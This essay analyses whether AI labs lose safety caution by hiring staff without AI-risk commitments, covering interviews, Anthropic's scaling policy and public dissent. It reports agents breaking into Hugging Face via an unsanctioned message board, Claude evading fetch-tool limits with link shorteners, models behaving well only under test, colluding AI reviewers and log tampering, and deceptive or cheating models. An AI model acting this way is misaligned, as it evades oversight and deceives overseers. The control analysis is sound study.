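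If Anthropic's account is right, its barrier between business software and model weights held. Keeping those systems apart is standard practice at any company with valuable secrets. Flaws in suppliers' software are also an old problem, and the risk grows with the number of suppliers. If a company uses 50 outside products and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that an intruder can use, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A bank's security team would therefore restrict what each product can reach. One intrusion isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic did this badly, since the same attack might have succeeded at most large companies. But it does show that attackers now have AI agents to search for such flaws, so routines that were adequate at these leaders' former companies may no longer be enough.

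### When the software looks for a way round

The people who attacked Anthropic's systems were outside the company, even if they used AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the lab was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the episode that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that many of them had joined the attack.

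Engineers often isolate programs so that one crash does not bring down the others. A barrier built for that purpose may leave a folder or service that two programs can both reach, because ordinary programs have no use for it. AI agents trying to finish a task may find it. With a thousand agents, the barrier has to hold between all 499,500 pairs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour of the same kind. In some cases Claude worked around restrictions on data, and in others it used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but they bear on whether routines from other industries will keep AI systems under control, because the model got past limits that were already in place.

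Reliability engineering mostly deals with unintentional faults, such as disk failures. But a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might misbehave only when it is not being monitored. Some reliability routines are still useful against such a model, while others can give false reassurance.

Access control carries over well because it restricts what a person or program can do, whatever their intentions. Banks do not let the employee who requests a large payment approve it, since some employees steal. A lab can let an AI agent propose a change to the software that monitors it, but require a person to install the change. People who have worked on fraud or security are used to intelligent opponents, so they may be more useful against misaligned models than people who have kept websites running. They would still have to adapt, because a dishonest bank clerk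 usually works alone and at human speed, and did not write the software that checks her work.

Incident review also transfers to AI labs, provided that reviewers can trust their evidence. Anthropic published its cases, notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House, much as airlines report small mishaps to try to prevent crashes. After an ordinary software fault, engineers can usually rely on the program's logs. But they need an independent record if an AI agent could have edited the logs, or if the main evidence is the agent's own explanation of what it did.

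Staged release is less dependable. A lab that offers a new model to a few users first can learn a lot about random faults. If $n$ requests produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n},$$

so 30,000 clean requests suggest fewer than one failure in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the model will behave later as it did during the trial. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, or has no opportunity to do harm until it receives more access, a larger trial would not reveal the problem.

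Converting old software into a new programming language is a much easier case. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude helped Anthropic do this for the service that handles requests to its models. AI spent a week writing the code, verification took months more, and the new version used 70% less processing power. People hope outsiders will bring the discipline to check work this patiently. But engineers can check a conversion by sending the same request to both versions and investigating any difference, while a new AI model has no older, trusted version to show how it should behave in every situation.

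Backup checks need the most care. In a data centre, engineers get high reliability from mediocre parts by using several, on the assumption that they rarely fail together. Suppose a lab has two AI reviewers look for sabotage in code, and each misses a fraction $q$ of it. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both miss the same piece of sabotage is

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 10%, two reviewers whose misses are unrelated would both miss 1% of the sabotage. Two copies of the same model whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 5.5%, and the figure could be far higher if the copies were cooperating with the saboteur. If the second reviewer were instead a human engineer who missed 20%, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI reviewer's, both would miss 2%. The lab would do better to pair its AI reviewer with the engineer than with a second copy of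 the model, even though she is less accurate.

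## Whether hires without AI-risk commitments weaken caution

Some people worry that hires without a commitment to reducing AI risk will dilute a lab's caution. A security engineer, for example, can protect a model's weights very well without believing that a release should ever wait for more safety tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may share this worry. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cited an unnamed source who said he had expressed concern about recruits joining for the money instead of the mission.

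### Complaints about newer recruits

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on the company's culture. That might mean the culture is slipping, or his effort might be why it has not slipped. He knows more than most people about who joins Anthropic, but the article does not describe any decision that hires without AI-risk commitments made worse.

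The five people who told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture said this had happened as the company grew. But growth brought customers, investors and a stock-market listing as well as thousands of new employees, any of which could have changed the culture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went much further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. His complaint was about the whole company, though, and its founders set its strategy.

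Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has said that the company hired many people who knew little about its mission. His remark is more directly relevant to the dilution argument because it concerns the hires themselves. However, people can learn about a mission after they join, and the remark does not show whether those who never did were less careful at work.

Anthropic's early staff did not all have the same motives either. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a lunch in autumn 2022, when the office held about forty people. Someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk. Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

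Vendrov also remembers commercial pressure from that time. He had hoped to help decide how AI could do the most good, but the company was pursuing uses such as automated customer support, which would bring in revenue, attract investment and pay for larger models. He was a junior employee, is writing from memory about a few months, and warns readers not to treat his account as a description of the company. Still, if he is right, Anthropic was already making compromises for money before most of its present staff arrived.

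### The culture interview

Anthropic tries to keep out people who care only about money. According to Axios' *Scoop*, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers receive suggested questions but not a full script, which may be why the accounts differ. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

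Daniela Amodei has said Anthropic has held culture interviews since its first day. The question about worthless shares seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous website for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. Anthropic may have added it because its shares had become valuable enough to attract people who did not care about the mission.

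A candidate who wants the job can easily guess the right answer. Some applicants to leading AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews, and press coverage has made this question easier to rehearse. Candidates who answer honestly may be the most likely to fail. One person wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and would want to do good and stay ethical while building a business that could last. The interviewer did not seem to like this answer. But someone can be unhappy about losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused the loss.

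A hypothetical example shows how screening applicants for concern about AI risk could go wrong. Suppose a lab's qualified applicants include some who worry about AI risk, some who have no opinion, and some who have studied the arguments and disagree with the founders. The worried applicants usually pass the interview. Half of those without an opinion pass because they have learned what to say, while most of those who disagree fail because they say what they think.

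| Applicants | Number | Share who pass | Hires | Share of applicants | Share of hires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried about AI risk | 400 | 85% | 340 | 40% | 58% |
| No opinion | 400 | 50% | 200 | 40% | 34% |
| Informed disagreement | 200 | 25% | 50 | 20% | 8% |

The screen raises the share of worried people, as the lab intended. But it also cuts the share of informed dissenters by more than half, so the lab loses much of the disagreement that outsiders were supposed to bring. The share of people who do not care barely falls, and they still make up a third of the new staff.

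This result depends on the pass rates, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. A good interviewer may notice a rehearsed answer, and some people indifferent to AI risk will not apply to a company that talks so much about catastrophe. Mowshowitz partly credits Anthropic's hiring for its relatively strong safety culture. The screen may therefore work reasonably well at keeping the company cautious, even if it also makes opinion more uniform.

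### Indifference and informed disagreement

Outsiders without an AI-risk commitment include people who have never thought about AI risk and people who have studied it and rejected the founders' conclusions. The two groups are likely to affect a lab differently. Suppose a safety researcher asks for two more weeks of testing. An engineer who has never thought about AI risk has no view on the danger, so she will probably do whatever her manager rewards or her colleagues usually do. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, people without a commitment likewise followed the convention around them. Such an engineer does not threaten an established routine, but she will not defend it when a deadline approaches.

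The informed dissenter might argue that the test cannot detect the danger the researcher fears, and that the lab should spend the two weeks on access controls. If he is right, the lab becomes safer. Otherwise, the researcher has to explain why the test is useful, and may improve it. The dissenter can also do harm by persuading people to drop a precaution that was protecting them, which an indifferent person is less likely to try.

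A lab that fears new hires will dilute its caution therefore has more reason to screen out indifferent candidates than dissenting ones, but asking how people feel about worthless shares is a poor way to tell them apart. The question about a moral quandary is more promising because the answer describes something the person has done. A hospital-software engineer might describe how she held back an update that her manager wanted, and what happened to her as a result. She could have done this without reading about AI. An interviewer could then ask her to explain the company's view of AI risk and where she thinks it is mistaken. Someone who has not thought about the subject will struggle with this, while a dissenter should find it easy. Candidates can rehearse these answers too, but it is harder to invent a detailed story that former colleagues could contradict than to say that money does not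 matter.

### Who loosened Anthropic's pledge

If outsiders made Anthropic less cautious, one might expect them to be behind its most prominent retreat on safety. In 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy committed it to pause developing and releasing more capable models if it could not first put adequate protections in place. The third version, announced on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

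Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. But he was hardly an outsider, since he had led the funder Open Philanthropy and helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined the company. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) adds that he is married to Daniela Amodei and once lived in a shared house whose residents at various times included Dario Amodei and two other future co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. Kaplan defended the change, saying that it would not help for Anthropic to stop training.

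Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose any changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the trust that elects most of its members. If Anthropic followed these rules, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the two people who formally proposed the new version. Outsiders probably had a say too, because the board included people from other industries, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. But the plan they considered came from people with long-standing AI-risk commitments.

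The timing does not fit dilution well either. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, broadened this exception to let Anthropic consider lowering its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees then, and most of the outsiders now on its staff had not yet joined.

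People also disagree about whether the third version made Anthropic less cautious. Williams and Freund were initially quite negative about it, and they still think that dropping the pause commitment makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Protection against theft of model weights by the most capable states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. However, Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised regular reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund also accepted that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission could have forced it to stop. They concluded that it was better to be honest about such limits than to keep a promise the company would not follow.

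The change is weak evidence that hires without AI-risk commitments weaken caution. People with those commitments led it, and it may have been an improvement rather than a loss of caution.

Hiring people without AI-risk commitments could still weaken a lab's caution in future. Much of a lab's safety work depends on people outside its safety teams. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, for example, needs engineers to maintain it and sales staff who will refuse exemptions to important customers. A firm rule can make an indifferent employee do this work properly because she knows that a release depends on it. Under vaguer rules, her personal beliefs matter more. Anthropic loosened its pledge at the start of a year in which it more than doubled its staff, so it may have come to rely more on employees' judgement at a time when it knew less about them. Its new policy includes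 a public list of safety goals that managers can enforce, but Anthropic describes them as "no hard commitments".

### Who dissents in public

Most of the best-known insiders who have criticised a lab's safety cared about AI risk before they arrived. Jan Leike had worked on AI safety at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI, where he helped lead a team working on how to control superhuman AI until he resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the resources it had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had studied AI risk before joining OpenAI, left that spring because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, wrote in a farewell letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". According to The Decoder, he said he had seen the same difficulty in himself. His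 letter suggests that commitment to reducing AI risk does not protect people from those pressures.

Jacob Coxon, who is harder to classify, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He had previously worked at OpenAI and still owned shares in it. In the version of an interview that The Bhutanese republished, he said he definitely regretted his work on the technology but that the world had looked very different three years earlier. He seems to have become much more worried while working at AI labs. If so, screening applicants by their past commitments could exclude a future dissenter.

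Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two current employees publicly supported some of Coxon's claims. One was Evan Hubinger, who had also worked on AI risk before he joined Anthropic.

It is tempting to conclude that outsiders do not speak up. Suppose 30% of a lab's staff had an earlier AI-risk commitment and everyone was equally likely to dissent in public. The chance that three dissenters picked at random would all come from this 30%, as Leike, Kokotajlo and Hubinger did, is only $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. But nobody picked these three at random. They are known because reporters and the safety community paid attention to them. If a committed person's dissent is five times as likely to become widely known, the chance that any one well-known dissenter comes from the 30% is

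$$\frac{5(0.3)}{5(0.3)+0.7}\approx 0.68,$$

and the chance that all three do is about 32%. A difference in visibility could therefore explain the pattern even if outsiders dissented just as often.

There are good reasons to expect safety researchers to object publicly more often than outside hires. A safety researcher who resigns has readers who understand her warning and perhaps friends who can offer her another job. An infrastructure engineer who thinks a release is reckless may tell her manager, lose the argument and leave for a bank without any press coverage. Anthropic's staff can also report possible breaches of the scaling policy through an anonymous channel, and Williams and Freund note that many employees can read its risk reports without redactions. Outside hires may raise concerns internally more often than publicly. But Peiter Zatko's complaints about Twitter show that a person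 hired for operational skill will sometimes take a safety dispute to the public, despite considerable personal consequences.

But the difference may also be real, because public dissent is risky and a person who expects a catastrophe has more reason to take the risk. Someone who joined for interesting work can quietly leave and find it elsewhere. A lab could learn more from internal reports if it asked staff to state, anonymously, whether they had worked on AI risk before joining. Even then, a low number of reports from outsiders would be hard to interpret, because outsiders might have less access to the decisions that most need challenging.

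A lab could also lose much of its caution through resignations, even if it hired no outsiders. The employees most worried about AI risk are the most likely to leave in protest, and their departure removes people who might have objected to the next release.

### Caution at OpenAI

If Brundage was right about OpenAI's hiring, the company should be a good place to look for the effects of dilution. But in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), also described a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

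A lab whose staff had never heard of its mission could still make this decision if it had a clear standard and someone with the authority to apply it. That is an important point against the strongest version of the dilution argument, that a company can be only as cautious as its average employee. However, OpenAI had been under unusual pressure since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and another incident could have been very damaging. The decision also does not show whether outsiders supported the delay or a few committed people forced it through. And a company can stop one obviously flawed model while its everyday precautions get weaker.

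Anthropic has also made choices that seemed likely to lose it money, even as its workforce grew. It limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest cybersecurity abilities, and lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. Axios doubted whether these choices had reduced Anthropic's overall revenue, since the Claude app topped US app-store rankings after the military dispute. These choices are therefore better evidence that Anthropic still acts on its principles than that it would keep doing so at a large financial loss.

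A lab's hiring policy does not by itself determine how its models behave. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, although Anthropic is known for screening its recruits more carefully. The difference does not show that OpenAI's staff are more cautious, because a model's tendency to cheat depends on how a lab trains it, and a technically skilled team could train an honest model without worrying about catastrophe.

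### Competition, equity and founder control

Competition may explain more of the labs' behaviour than the beliefs of their new staff do. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." A lab staffed entirely by people worried about AI risk would face the same pressure, and their worry might make them race harder.

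Imagine a careful lab that will build very powerful AI first if it does not pause, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A pause for more safety work would halve that risk to 5%, but would have a probability $q$ of letting a less careful rival get there first. If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is 20%, pausing reduces the overall risk only when

$$0.05(1-q)+0.20q<0.10,$$

which means that $q$ must be below one-third. If the rival's risk is only 12%, the lab should pause as long as $q$ is below about 71%. Two equally worried people could therefore disagree about pausing because they have different opinions of the rival. A lab's staff have an obvious motive to think badly of its competitors, and Coxon said that fear of OpenAI and China at Anthropic sometimes seemed excessive. An outsider who used to work for one of those competitors might be able to correct the estimate.

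Wealth affects people with and without AI-risk commitments. At Anthropic's IPO price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. An estimated 598 employees other than the founders, about 11% of the staff, had at least $100 million. Most of them probably joined early, when shares were cheap. If a safety delay cut the share price by 5%, an early employee with $100 million would lose $5 million, while a recent recruit with $1 million would lose $50,000. The recruit may feel her loss more, but the largest sums belong to people who were there before most of the outsiders.

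Promising to give the money away reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. When Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked whether he wanted to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. Someone who makes such a pledge gains less personally from a higher share price. But if she plans to give to AI safety research, a lower price leaves less money for work she believes could prevent a catastrophe, so she has an unselfish reason to avoid a delay.

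The founders' voting control also limits how much employees' attitudes can affect a decision as large as a pause. Amodei, one of the founders, wrote in late 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Fore also reported his claim that Anthropic had given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

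Hires without AI-risk commitments would most plausibly weaken caution in decisions that founders never see. Amodei can decide whether to release a model, but he cannot check every exemption from a safety filter or every test that an engineer skips. A lab could look for differences in these smaller decisions by showing its staff anonymised cases from its own past and asking what they would have done. If 60% of people with earlier AI-risk commitments would have delayed a particular release, compared with 50% of outsiders, the lab would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. Anthropic has enough employees for that. It would also have to compare people in similar jobs, since a salesperson and a safety researcher might answer differently even if they had joined with the same beliefs.
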